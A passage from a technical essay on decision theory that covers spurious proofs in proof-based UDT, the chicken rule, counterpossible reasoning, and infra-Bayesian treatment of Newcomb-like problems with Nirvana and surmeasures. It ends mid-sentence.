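The motive for replacing conditional probability was that in a deterministic world every act except the chosen one has probability zero, so EDT has nothing to compare the chosen act with. The agent may still be able to prove an implication such as "if my program outputs *a*, utility is *u*" from the world's source code, however unlikely *a* is.

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives this idea a precise form and credits it jointly to Vladimir Nesov. Call the agent's program A and the world's program U. Leaving out one safeguard for now, the agent does two things:

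1. For each act *a*, it looks for a utility *u* such that it can prove "if A outputs *a*, then U returns *u*".
2. It takes the act with the highest utility found.

The proofs use a formal system strong enough to describe what programs do, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The agent also has an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement has a proof, so its search for proofs always ends.

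In Newcomb's problem, U runs A twice, once to fill the closed box and once to pay the agent. The agent can prove from U's code alone that U returns $1,000,000 if it outputs "one box" and $1,000 if it outputs "both boxes", so it takes one box. The prediction and the choice change together because they come from the same program, and the agent can work this out without using probabilities.

The weak point is how formal logic treats the word "if". The statement "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false, regardless of Q. If P is the claim that the agent takes a certain act, then P is false when the agent rejects that act.

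### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take $5 or $10, and U returns the amount it takes. It is easy to prove that taking the $5 gives utility 5 and taking the $10 gives utility 10, which favours the $10. But suppose the agent can also prove that it will not take the $10. It can then prove "if I take the $10, utility is *u*" for every *u*, including 10, 0 and a million. If it finds the proof for 0 first, it assigns the $10 a utility of 0 and takes the $5. A proof that works only because the act won't happen is called spurious.

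*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explains how an agent could prove what it will reject before it has chosen. This can happen if the agent knows the order in which it searches for proofs, and knows that it would find a proof that the $10 returns 0 before any other proof about the $10.

1. The agent can prove from U's code that taking the $5 returns 5, and it will find this proof.
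2. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes the $5.
3. Then there is also a proof that it does not take the $10, and hence a proof that taking the $10 returns 0.
4. Given its search order, the agent finds that proof first and scores the $10 at 0.
5. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.

So if there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, the agent takes it. The formal system can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. The system therefore proves that the agent takes the $5, so the agent takes it.

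None of these steps is a mistake. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in the formal sense, because the agent doesn't take the $10. Searching longer for proofs doesn't help. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that takes the $10 by default and switches only if it can prove that the $5 is better, and they show that with a long enough search it always takes the $5.

They also explain why people rarely notice anything like this in themselves. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might make an absurd prediction about taking the $5, such as "I'd have to be blind!" This does no harm because the $5 still looks worse, whereas the formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the $10, the better option.

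The problem remains even if the agent is somewhat uncertain about the world. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the same reasoning about the case where it does.

Looking for short proofs first is a more promising idea. It works in the simple problem because the genuine proofs are very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that one can replace U with a program that provably behaves the same way but is harder to predict. A genuine proof then has to cover the added complications, and a spurious proof, which skips them, may be shorter. Slepnev reports that an earlier version of UDT capped proof length, but the cap was an arbitrary number that nothing in the world program could justify.

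*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives a stranger case. Act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and act 2 pays 5. The agent takes act 1 only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that act 1 pays 10. If it did take act 1, Peano arithmetic would prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent. So there is a fairly direct proof that if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0. But Peano arithmetic is consistent, and it seems clear that an agent taking act 1 would get 10.

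Checking proofs for validity doesn't solve the problem either, because spurious proofs are valid. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that accepts a proof from outside, checks it and acts on the result. A malicious supplier can give the agent a spurious proof that passes the check.

### When the rejected prize is infinite

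This constructed variant replaces the $10 with an infinite reward, so U returns 5 for one act and ∞ for the other. The same five steps apply, with a spurious proof that taking the infinite reward returns 0, and the agent takes the $5.

The size of the prize makes no difference because the spurious proof doesn't depend on the utility U assigns to the rejected act. Benson-Tilsen notes that in the finite case the rejected act's true utility "may be arbitrarily large" without the agent choosing it. If the prize is infinite, the agent still rejects the act, and its loss is infinite.

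The agent ranks outcomes without weighting them by probabilities, so the product 0 × ∞ doesn't arise. It only has to know that ∞ is greater than 5. If it finds the honest proof, it takes the infinite reward without needing the zero convention, a bound on utility or an infinitesimal.

Infinite utility also introduces a new possible error, overrating an act, but a correct proof system cannot allow it. Suppose the choice is again between $5 and $10, and the agent includes infinite utility among the values it considers. If it could prove that it will not take the $5, it could also prove that taking the $5 brings an infinite reward. Acting on the second proof, it would take the $5, which would make the conclusion of the first proof false. A spurious proof that underrates an act avoids this contradiction, because the agent rejects the act and the spurious statement stays true.

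### Playing chicken with the universe

The safeguard left out of Slepnev's algorithm above uses this difference. Before looking for any utilities, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not do some act. If it can, it does that act immediately. This rule, which Benson-Tilsen credits to Nesov, is usually called "playing chicken with the universe".

Suppose the formal system proved that the agent will not take the $10. The agent would then take the $10, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So if the system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent never has to carry out its threat. (Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency, which only excludes contradictions. A consistent system can still prove something false.)

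The rule also eliminates spurious proofs. From U's code, the agent can prove that taking the $10 returns 10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 returns 0, it could prove that it doesn't take the $10, which the rule excludes. Each act therefore has only one provable utility, and the agent takes the $10. In the constructed variant, it takes the infinite reward. Slepnev's agent is still a deterministic program in a deterministic world, but its determinism is "just out of the formal system's reach".

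Benson-Tilsen shows that a suitable search order can serve the same purpose. For each act, the agent goes through a list of possible utilities and keeps the first one it can prove. Every list starts with a formal symbol, ∞, that ranks above every real payoff. If the agent could prove that it rejects some act, it would score that act at ∞ and have to take an act with that score. Since no act pays ∞, the system would again be unsound. In Benson-Tilsen's model, the only search orders that guarantee the best result are those that start every list with ∞ or with the highest possible utility.

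A constructed example shows why starting from a large finite number is not enough. One act yields two million and the other yields an infinite reward. The agent starts by trying a value of two million for the first act and one million for the second. If it could prove that it rejects the infinite reward, it would score that reward at one million and take the two million. By Löb's theorem, it does take the two million. Any finite starting value can fail this way if another act yields more, so an agent that might be offered an infinite reward has to start from infinity.

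Benson-Tilsen doesn't think the chicken rule is a fully satisfactory solution. The agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and it might not keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The algorithm also needs a proof about every act and, as Slepnev describes it, fails if it can't find one. This can easily happen when the world contains other agents that are also searching for proofs.

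The rule can also mislead the agent about what an act would lead to. In one known problem, act 2 yields 5, and act 1 yields 10 unless there is a proof that the agent won't take it, in which case it yields 0. No such proof exists, so act 1 would really yield 10. But using Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that it would take act 1 only by playing chicken, that is, only if there were such a proof. It concludes that act 1 would yield 0, so it takes act 2. This is much like the Troll Bridge problem, with playing chicken in place of exploration.

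*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a further difficulty with the chicken rule. An agent might picture a number just before choosing it, and never at any other time. Someone with brain scans could then show which number it will choose. The chicken rule applies only to proofs about the act, so a closely correlated fact, such as the picture, can let spurious reasoning back in.

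### Two attempts to formalise counterpossibles

These problems arise because the agent has to reason about something impossible. If a program outputs "$5" on some input, the claim that it outputs "$10" on the same input contradicts arithmetic. A conditional with an impossible "if" part is called a counterpossible. Some counterpossibles make good sense, and *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of P = NP, the unproved claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can imagine how P = NP would break the encryption used on the Internet, and this reasoning would still seem right if someone proved that P ≠ NP.

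Their first attempt uses a graph in which one node stands for the output of the agent's algorithm and arrows lead from it to whatever depends on it. To score an act, the agent sets the node to that act, follows the arrows to work out the effects, and calculates the expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, both players' choices depend on the same node, so the agent compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates. The calculation doesn't use the probability that the agent would choose the act, so it also works for acts with probability zero.

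But nobody knows how to draw the graph in general. Someone starting from a detailed physical description would have to recognise the agent's algorithm wherever it appears, even in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. Finding every exact copy would still not be enough, because an opponent might do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. There is also no rule for how changing one algorithm's output should affect others that never refer to it, such as the decisions of someone with only a rough idea of how the agent behaves. Eight years later, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* still concluded that a graphical version of functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, would need something like "a formal theory of logical causality".

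Their second attempt is proof search, which doesn't require finding the agent in the world because any proof about what U returns must account for every copy of the agent. The agent considers outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act that provably leads to the one it is considering. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, the outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0. Neither act provably leads to 3, but cooperating provably leads to 2, so the agent cooperates.

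Searching from the top makes the chicken rule unnecessary when the algorithm evaluates its own choice, for the reason Benson-Tilsen gives, but the search fails when the algorithm evaluates another program. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where "High" yields 3, "Medium" yields 2 and "Low" yields 1. The program provably never outputs "Medium", so there is a proof that "Medium" would yield 3. If the algorithm considers "Medium" before "High", it names "Medium" as the program's best act. If we extended their example by putting infinite utility at the top of the list, the algorithm would assign "Medium" infinite utility, though no output yields that in this world.

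The longer paper by Soares and Fallenstein also describes a strategic weakness, using a game that it credits to Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. Each gets that many dollars if the total is 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. The human knows that the agent can predict them, and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. The agent gets $1 and the human gets $9, although the agent is the better predictor and its proofs are all correct.

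### The null policy returns

Proof search also needs a definite outcome for each act, and most real choices involve chance. The obvious extension scores each policy by its expected utility given the logical statement "my algorithm outputs this policy". Soares and Fallenstein object that this brings back the problem they found in EDT. If the algorithm outputs some other policy, the statement is false, and an agent that knows enough about its own code gives it probability zero. The expected utility is then 0/0. Being updateless doesn't help, because it is the policy that has probability zero, not an observation.

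Benson-Tilsen describes the probabilistic problem as the successor to spurious proofs. In the proof-based version, every implication about a rejected act was provable, whereas in the probabilistic version, probabilities conditional on that act are undefined. The chicken rule, which tells an agent to take any act that has probability zero, is also weaker here. In the framework Benson-Tilsen considers, following it might give rejected acts only infinitesimal probability. The acts' scores would then be defined, but if an infinite reward were on offer, an agent that weighted the reward by those infinitesimals would need to know how small they are relative to the size of the reward.

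Popper functions don't obviously solve the problem either, because their rules cover only possible conditions and the condition here is a logical falsehood. An agent could remain uncertain about its own output until it has worked it out, and give each policy a positive probability in the meantime. Soares and Fallenstein thought a better account of logical uncertainty might help, but they didn't have one and were unsure whether a satisfactory general method exists.

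### What follows from an impossible supposition

Philosophers disagree about whether counterpossibles can be false. The traditional view, vacuism, holds that they are all true, because nothing possible could make them false. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) illustrates the objection to vacuism with Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, but "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false. A vacuist has to accept both, just as the agent in the five-and-ten problem accepts both that taking the $10 would bring 10 and that it would bring 0.

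Huang and Wen's logic allows some counterpossibles to be false. It separates worlds that obey classical logic from "anti-logical" worlds that need not. Gold with atomic number 50 is impossible given what gold is, but it involves no logical contradiction, so one can still reason about it classically. In an anti-logical world, the model assigns each statement a truth value separately, so a contradiction no longer implies everything.

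For decision theory, this blocks the bad inference but doesn't tell the agent what payoff to infer instead. If the agent keeps all of arithmetic and supposes that its program gives the wrong output, it is supposing a contradiction, which holds in an anti-logical world. The logic allows "I get 10" to be true there in one model, "I get 0" in another, and "I get an infinite reward" in a third. If the agent gives up some arithmetic to avoid the contradiction, it has to choose which parts, and the payoff may depend on that choice.

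The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar complaint about functional decision theory, which asks what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output. Its defenders don't explain how to calculate probabilities under that supposition, and Schwarz doubts that they needed to suppose something mathematically false.

Logical consequence can also be a bad guide when none of the implications is vacuous. Pruss (2026), in *Action-guiding counterfactuals*, imagines Alice, who by her nature cannot lie and knows everything about human affairs. Someone asks her whether there is poverty. If she said "There is no poverty", it would follow that there was none. A world without poverty is much better, so she says it. Pruss calls this absurd, because her answer cannot affect poverty.

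This is awkward for proof-based UDT, which relies on the same kind of inference in Newcomb's problem, where the agent infers from "I take one box" that the box is already full. A defender can reply that the prediction depends on the agent's algorithm, whereas poverty doesn't depend on what Alice says. That seems right, but "if P then Q" doesn't show which depends on the other. The reply requires a logical graph whose arrows show these dependencies, and nobody has a general method for drawing the arrows.

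### Modelling oneself from outside

*Addressing decision theory's simulation problem* (2026) starts from how people think. A cook gives almost no probability to putting a hand on a hot stove because the cook has a detailed idea of what would happen. An ideal agent that knows everything its beliefs imply can't reason this way about an act it has ruled out, because anything at all follows from supposing that it takes that act.

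The post suggests that agents could model themselves as if they were somebody else. People already do this when they set an alarm, since they have to guess how sleepy their future self will be, much as they would guess about another person. An agent could likewise use its methods for predicting others to simulate what it would do and what would follow, without treating its own choice as already settled.

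This is a plausible description of how people avoid the five-and-ten problem. But the stove example is easier than the formal one, because the cook's probability is only close to zero and ordinary conditioning still works. Treating oneself as a separate agent also leaves open what else should change with the simulated choice. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the copy's choice has to change too, while in Alice's case the amount of poverty must not. The post concedes that it is "kicking the can even further down the road", because it doesn't explain how an agent comes to treat something as external.

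### Whether a null act gets a value

Proof-based UDT gives a rejected act the right value in the five-and-ten problem if the agent plays chicken, because the agent then cannot prove which act it will reject. Anyone who assumes that arithmetic is sound can prove that this agent takes the $10, which makes every statement of the form "if it takes the $5, utility is *u*" provable again. The value therefore depends on a limit to what the agent can prove about itself, and there is no general rule for valuing an act known not to happen.

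The method helps even less with null states. An agent may be able to prove which lottery it enters by buying the dart ticket, but to rank that lottery against a guaranteed 10 units it still needs a value for 0 × ∞ or some other way to compare the two. Logical consequence can connect an act to its results only after someone has specified what those results are worth and what depends on the act. For null acts, the method avoids the missing conditional probability but requires an account of what depends on the act, and so far such accounts exist only for worlds simple enough to write out as a short program.

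## Assigning infinite reward to false predictions

Benson-Tilsen's agent starts every list of possible utilities with infinity, which stops it from proving that it will reject an act. Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Appel's theory of choice, uses infinity similarly for predictions. In this theory, an agent that contradicts a prediction about itself receives an imaginary infinite reward, which Kosoy and Appel call Nirvana. The agent plans for the worst case. Since an infinite reward is never the worst case, the agent plans as if every prediction about it were true.

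The agent can score any policy this way, even one it is certain not to follow, because the calculation never divides by the policy's probability. But 0 × ∞ appears again when a false prediction keeps the agent out of the only situation where it could have proved the prediction wrong.

### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy explains the motive for the theory on the podcast AXRP (2021). An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its confidence over hypotheses that each assign a probability to everything that could happen. The real world is usually too complex for any of these hypotheses to be correct, especially if it contains other agents trying to predict this one. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. If the world were an endless sequence of bits, for example, a hypothesis could fix every second bit at zero and leave the others open. Formally,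 this hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which every second bit is zero with probability 1.

Uncertainty without probabilities is known as Knightian uncertainty. To score a policy under it, the agent uses the lowest expected utility that the hypothesis allows:

V(π) = min E(U | π, e), over all environments e in the set B,

where B contains every environment compatible with the hypothesis, and E(U | π, e) is the expected utility of following the policy π in the environment e. The agent chooses the policy with the highest score. Kosoy and Appel describe the minimum as the choice of an adversary, "Murphy", who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst environment for it. Murphy is only a name for the minimum in the formula, and the agent need not believe that anyone is working against it.

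*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with a gambling machine that has two arms. Each arm pays 1 with some probability, which can change before every pull in a way the agent does not understand. The probability always stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent pulls arm 2 because its worst case is better, 0.4 rather than 0.3. It would keep doing so even if arm 1 had paid more often in the past, because past results do not help predict the next pull.

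If a hypothesis contains only one environment, the minimum is the expected utility in that environment. An agent can also hold several hypotheses and assign a prior probability to each. It then averages the worst-case expected utilities of the hypotheses, weighted by the prior.

### Building the prediction into the environment

The environments in B respond to what the agent does, whereas a predictor such as Omega responds to what the agent *would* do. Kosoy and Appel convert one into the other as follows:

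1. For each policy the agent could have, write an environment in which the predictor has predicted that policy. The prediction is now a fixed part of the environment.
2. Add a rule that sends the agent to Nirvana if it ever does something the prediction rules out.
3. Put all these environments into one set, B.
4. Score each policy by its worst case over B.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, B has two members. In one, the predictor expects the agent to take one box and has put $1,000,000 in the closed box. In the other, she expects it to take both and has left the closed box empty. The agent gets Nirvana if the prediction is false, so its worst case is a true prediction. That gives it $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one box.

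On AXRP, Kosoy concedes that a state of infinite utility "sounds weird at first", but points out that the agent's experience can never refute it. The predictor is always right, so the agent never sees what follows a false prediction.

Hájek's objection to Pascal's Wager relies on a property of infinity that is useful here. Any positive chance of Nirvana has infinite expected utility, so Murphy has to avoid every environment in which the agent has even a small chance of exposing a false prediction.

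The device would backfire if some policy led to Nirvana in every environment, because the agent would choose that policy and neglect everything else for a reward it would never receive. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that, for every policy, B contains at least one environment with no chance of Nirvana. The procedure above meets this requirement because B always contains the environment with the true prediction.

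### Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor

In Kosoy and Appel's version of transparent Newcomb, Omega puts $100 in a see-through box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. Otherwise Omega leaves the box empty. A second box always contains $1. A policy specifies whether the agent takes one box or two on seeing a full box, and whether it takes one or two on seeing an empty one. There are four policies and four possible predictions, which gives sixteen combinations. The entries below are in dollars, and ∞ stands for Nirvana.

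| Agent's policy | Predicted: always one-box | Predicted: one-box only if full | Predicted: one-box only if empty | Predicted: always two-box | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 100 | 100 | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| One-box only if full | 100 | 100 | ∞ | 1 | 1 |
| One-box only if empty | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| Always two-box | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

"One-box only if full" ties with "always two-box" at $1. This is wrong by UDT's standards, because a perfect predictor would give $100 to an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full and $1 to one that always two-boxes.

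The tie comes from the entry of 1 in the second row. Omega has wrongly predicted that the agent will always take two boxes, so it leaves the box empty. The agent sees the empty box and takes both, as Omega predicted. The agent would not take both if the box were full, but it never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction. Nirvana therefore has probability zero in this environment, and the calculation treats zero times infinity as zero.

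### Noise and surmeasures

The tie disappears if Omega sometimes makes a mistake when filling the box. Suppose that, with probability 0.01, it fills the box when it meant to leave it empty, or the reverse. Then even if Omega has predicted "always two-box", an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full has a 1% chance of seeing a full box, taking only that box and reaching Nirvana. Its expected utility in this environment is therefore infinite, so Murphy has to use the true prediction, under which the agent expects 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1 = $99.01. Always two-boxing gives an expected 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101 = $2.

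The probability of error, ε, hardly matters as long as it is positive. The policy of one-boxing only if the box is full is worth 100 − 99ε dollars, which approaches $100 as ε shrinks. At ε = 0, however, the value drops to $1, because the agent's score in the environment with the false prediction is infinite for every positive ε but only $1 at ε = 0. Murphy can therefore use the limiting environment despite having to avoid the environments that approach it.

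Trembles by the agent can serve the same purpose as errors by Omega. Kosoy and Appel describe an agent that knows what it intends to do but sometimes does the opposite because of a coin toss. Omega foresees the toss and, when it will reverse the agent's action, reverses its own usual decision about filling the box. Suppose Omega wrongly predicts that the agent will always intend to take both boxes. On the rare occasions when the coin reverses the agent's action, Omega fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to take only that one, which contradicts the prediction. The agent therefore goes to Nirvana, even though the coin makes it take both boxes.

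Kosoy and Appel also have a solution that needs no noise. It uses surmeasures, which are ordinary measures with a label, "possible" or "impossible", for each way of reaching Nirvana. Any route with positive probability must be labelled "possible", but a route with probability zero can be too. They write the probability of a zero-probability route labelled "possible" as 0⁺ and count its contribution as infinite, so Murphy has to avoid it. In transparent Newcomb, the full box that would expose Omega's false prediction has probability 0⁺ instead of zero. The following table, calculated from the same payoffs, compares the worst cases.

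| Agent's policy | Perfect predictor, ordinary measures | 1% error | Perfect predictor, surmeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $0 | $99 | $100 |
| One-box only if full | $1 | $99.01 | $100 |
| One-box only if empty | $0 | $1.01 | $0 |
| Always two-box | $1 | $2 | $1 |

With surmeasures, each policy gets the score UDT would assign it. The two policies that one-box when the box is full tie at $100, because a perfect predictor never shows an empty box under either policy.

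The symbol 0⁺ resembles an infinitesimal, but using it doesn't require choosing a particular one. A surmeasure records only whether Nirvana is possible, and any possibility is enough to rule the environment out. This works because the agent never receives Nirvana. It would be a poor way to treat a reward the agent could actually receive, because every zero-probability chance of an infinite reward would outweigh every finite good.

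### Pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

Whether a problem needs surmeasures depends on a condition that Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausality. As Kosoy explained informally on AXRP, what happens cannot depend on the agent's choices in a situation that has probability zero. More precisely, if a pseudocausal hypothesis allows a probability distribution over outcomes for an agent with policy π, it must also allow that distribution for any policy π′ that differs from π only in situations to which the distribution gives probability zero.

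Perfect transparent Newcomb violates pseudocausality. An agent that always two-boxes is certain to find the box empty and take both. The policy of one-boxing only if the box is full differs from always two-boxing only when the box is full, which has probability zero for the agent that always two-boxes. Pseudocausality would therefore require that an agent with the other policy might also be certain to find the box empty, but a perfect predictor would fill the box for it.

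An acausal hypothesis does not have to meet the condition. It directly lists, for each policy, what might happen to an agent that has it, so it can represent perfect transparent Newcomb without mentioning Nirvana. Surmeasures are necessary only for translating such a hypothesis back into a set of environments that respond to what the agent does. (Strictly, pseudocausal hypotheses are a special kind of acausal hypothesis, but people usually call a problem acausal only if it fails the test.)

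Most of the standard puzzles are pseudocausal:

- Newcomb's problem, with the usual closed box.
- Counterfactual mugging.
- XOR blackmail, in which a letter arrives only if a particular claim about the agent's response is true.
- Death in Damascus, in which a traveller chooses a city to hide in and Death has predicted the choice.
- Transparent Newcomb, if Omega has some chance of making a mistake.

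Perfect predictors cause no difficulty when a policy makes a bad situation worse to stop it from arising. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to give in, the bad situation arises and the agent can prove the prediction wrong. They do cause difficulty when the agent has to give something up in a good situation to bring that situation about. In transparent Newcomb, the agent has to leave $1 behind when the box is full. If the predictor wrongly expects it to take the $1, the agent never sees a full box.

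Ordinary measures give the right answer in a variant of transparent Newcomb from *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, even though the predictor is perfect and both boxes are transparent. In this variant, the predictor leaves one box empty only if it predicts that the agent will take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take one box if it is empty and both if it is full, which brings $1,001,000. Ordinary measures are enough here because, if the predictor wrongly left the box empty, the agent would take one box and contradict the prediction.

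Failing on the acausal cases may not be a defect. Kosoy suggests on AXRP that pseudocausality could serve as a condition of fairness, since one can always invent a problem that penalises a particular kind of agent. But perfect transparent Newcomb doesn't look unfair in that way, because its payoffs depend on what agents would do, as in ordinary Newcomb's problem, and UDT handles it without trouble. Pseudocausality is easier to defend as a limit on what an agent can learn, because experience would never reveal how Omega responds to a choice the agent never gets to make.

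### Updating and agreement with UDT

An agent that plans for the worst case can easily change its mind after an observation. If it conditions every distribution in its set on what it has seen, it ignores the branches that did not happen, even though its original plan may have balanced losses in one branch against gains in another. Kosoy gives the example of counterfactual mugging, where the agent plans to pay but prefers to refuse after seeing tails.

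The infra-Bayesian update keeps a record of the other branches. Each member of the set consists of a constant and a measure that need not add up to 1. When the agent observes something, it removes the outcomes that the observation rules out, without rescaling the rest. It then adds the expected utility of the removed outcomes to the constant.

Suppose the coin has landed tails in counterfactual mugging with the usual stakes of $100 and $10,000. The calculation below applies the update to the two environments with built-in predictions.

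- If Omega predicted that the agent would pay, the heads branch was worth ½ × 10,000, so the constant is 5,000. Paying now scores 5,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950. Refusing contradicts the prediction and leads to Nirvana.
- If Omega predicted that the agent would refuse, the constant is 0. Refusing scores 0, and paying leads to Nirvana.

In the worst case, paying is therefore worth 4,950 and refusing is worth 0, the same values UDT assigned before the toss. The agent pays even though it has taken the observation into account.

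Kosoy and Appel prove that this holds in general. When an agent compares two ways of continuing after an observation, while keeping fixed what it would have done after any other observation, its ranking after the update always matches its ranking of the two complete policies at the start. The update requires a utility function as well as a probability, because the agent has to know the utility of the branches that the observation ruled out.

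Another theorem connects infra-Bayesianism with UDT. If the agent faces a single environment that depends on its policy, the policies with the highest infra-Bayesian score are exactly those with the highest expected utility by UDT's formula. If the agent considers a set of such environments without assigning them probabilities, it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in its worst environment. The theorem requires that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. It therefore covers a repeated Newcomb's problem in which Omega fills the box if it predicts one-boxing for the next 100 rounds, but not one in which Omega must predict one-boxing forever.

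Kosoy said on AXRP that UDT had no full mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism. The theorem partly supports this, but it starts from a description of how the world responds to each policy. Proof-based UDT was an attempt to derive that description from source code. An infra-Bayesian agent is given the description or tries to learn it from repeated experience, so infra-Bayesianism avoids the problem of logical counterfactuals without solving it.

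This approach doesn't help with null observations unrelated to a predictor, such as the screen that shows exactly where a dart landed. The original theory allows only finitely many observations at each step, so it does not cover the screen. Even without that restriction, updating on an observation to which every environment gives probability zero would leave no measure. All continuations would then have the same score, so UDT would still be indifferent about what to do at q.

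### Infinite reward, or the best finite one

Kosoy and Appel also consider a finite Nirvana, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step forever, where 1 is the highest reward possible in a single step. This simplifies the mathematics and fits better with theories of learning, but it covers fewer problems. A finite reward may not be enough to deter Murphy if the agent is unlikely to expose the false prediction, or would expose it only much later.

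The noisy version of transparent Newcomb shows what goes wrong if Nirvana is worth only $101, the most anyone can win in the game. If Omega wrongly predicts "always two-box", an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full has a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of Nirvana. Its expected payoff is 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2, far less than the $99.01 it expects when Omega predicts it correctly, so Murphy uses the false prediction. Always two-boxing is also worth $2, so the two policies tie again.

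Repeating the game can break this tie. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a more recent exposition of the theory, uses finite rewards and treats Newcomb-like problems as games that an agent plays many times. Outcome probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of a logical contradiction, such as an agent taking two boxes when the predictor has correctly foreseen that it will take one. The agent minimises its expected loss on a scale from 0 to 1. Missing probability adds no loss, so a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome.

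Each false prediction gives the agent another chance to reach a contradiction. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* calculates that if the agent one-boxes only when the box is full, and Murphy uses the false prediction in all n rounds, the average loss is proportional to (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. The loss from always two-boxing stays proportional to 1 − ε, however many rounds are played. The two policies tie in one round, but one-boxing only when the box is full is better over enough rounds.

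Murphy can do better by mixing true and false predictions, so the improvement is gradual. For example, with an error rate of 1%, 1,000 rounds, and the usual prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, Murphy's best plan is to mispredict in about 100 rounds. The agent's average loss is then roughly 0.04, compared with 0.99 for always two-boxing.

The same work proves a general result for pseudocausal problems. As the agent gives more and more weight to the future, the lowest loss in the infra-Bayesian model approaches the lowest loss in the actual problem, and policies that are optimal for the model in this limit are also optimal for the problem. Perfect transparent Newcomb remains an exception because its error rate ε is zero, so (1 − ε)ⁿ stays at 1 and the false prediction is never exposed, however many rounds are played.

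The newer formulation also makes Nirvana look less arbitrary. Kosoy explains on AXRP that an impossible event can be represented by an empty set of probability distributions. The minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention, because the set contains nothing that would lower it. If utilities range only from 0 to 1, the corresponding value is 1. The infinite reward for a false prediction therefore follows from the worst-case formula when the agent derives a contradiction.

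### Why Nirvana says nothing about real infinite rewards

Nirvana marks certain combinations of policy and prediction as ones Murphy cannot use. It never appears in any policy's final score, and the utilities of real outcomes are bounded. Infra-Bayesianism therefore does not determine how much an agent should pay for the dart ticket.

We can apply the worst-case rule alone to an infinite prize in the earlier version of Pascal's Wager, where a religious life without God is worth 9 units and an irreligious life is worth 10. If the agent's hypothesis allows any probability of God's existence from 0 to 0.1, the worst case for wagering is a probability of 0, which gives 9, less than the 10 from refusing, so the agent refuses. If the hypothesis allows only probabilities from 0.01 to 0.1, the worst case for wagering is infinite. Wagering then beats refusing, but it again ties with Hájek's coin toss.

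So under this rule, an infinite prize has no effect on the decision if zero is one of the probabilities left open, and otherwise it determines the decision. The agent still has to decide whether zero is a reasonable probability for God's existence, which philosophers were already arguing about.

### How the theory differs from EDT

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objects that the Nirvana trick looks like EDT in disguise, in which the agent gives no credence to worlds where Omega is wrong. The reply is that this is correct for Newcomb's problem, but the two theories behave differently elsewhere.

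XOR blackmail is one such case. An agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the agent perfectly, sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. Given the letter, paying is excellent evidence that the house is free of termites, so an EDT agent pays.

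The infra-Bayesian agent compares policies. If it would pay, and the blackmailer predicts this, it loses $1,000 whenever there are no termites and $1,000,000 whenever there are, for an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. If it would refuse, it loses only the $1,000,000 in the 1% of cases with termites, or $10,000 on average. A false prediction would give it a positive chance of contradicting the blackmailer under either policy, so Murphy cannot use one, and the agent therefore refuses. This result also requires the agent to score the policy from before the letter arrived, since EDT can remove false predictions too and still pays.

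The theory also has an answer to the Cosmic Ray problem, in which an agent takes the right-hand path only when a cosmic ray has damaged it, so EDT rates that path badly. Appel replaces EDT's conditional expectation with a sum that needs no division. To score an act, the agent adds up the utility of the outcomes in which it performs the act, weighted by their original probabilities, and counts all the remaining probability as if it led to the best possible outcome. If utilities run from 0 to 1, this gives

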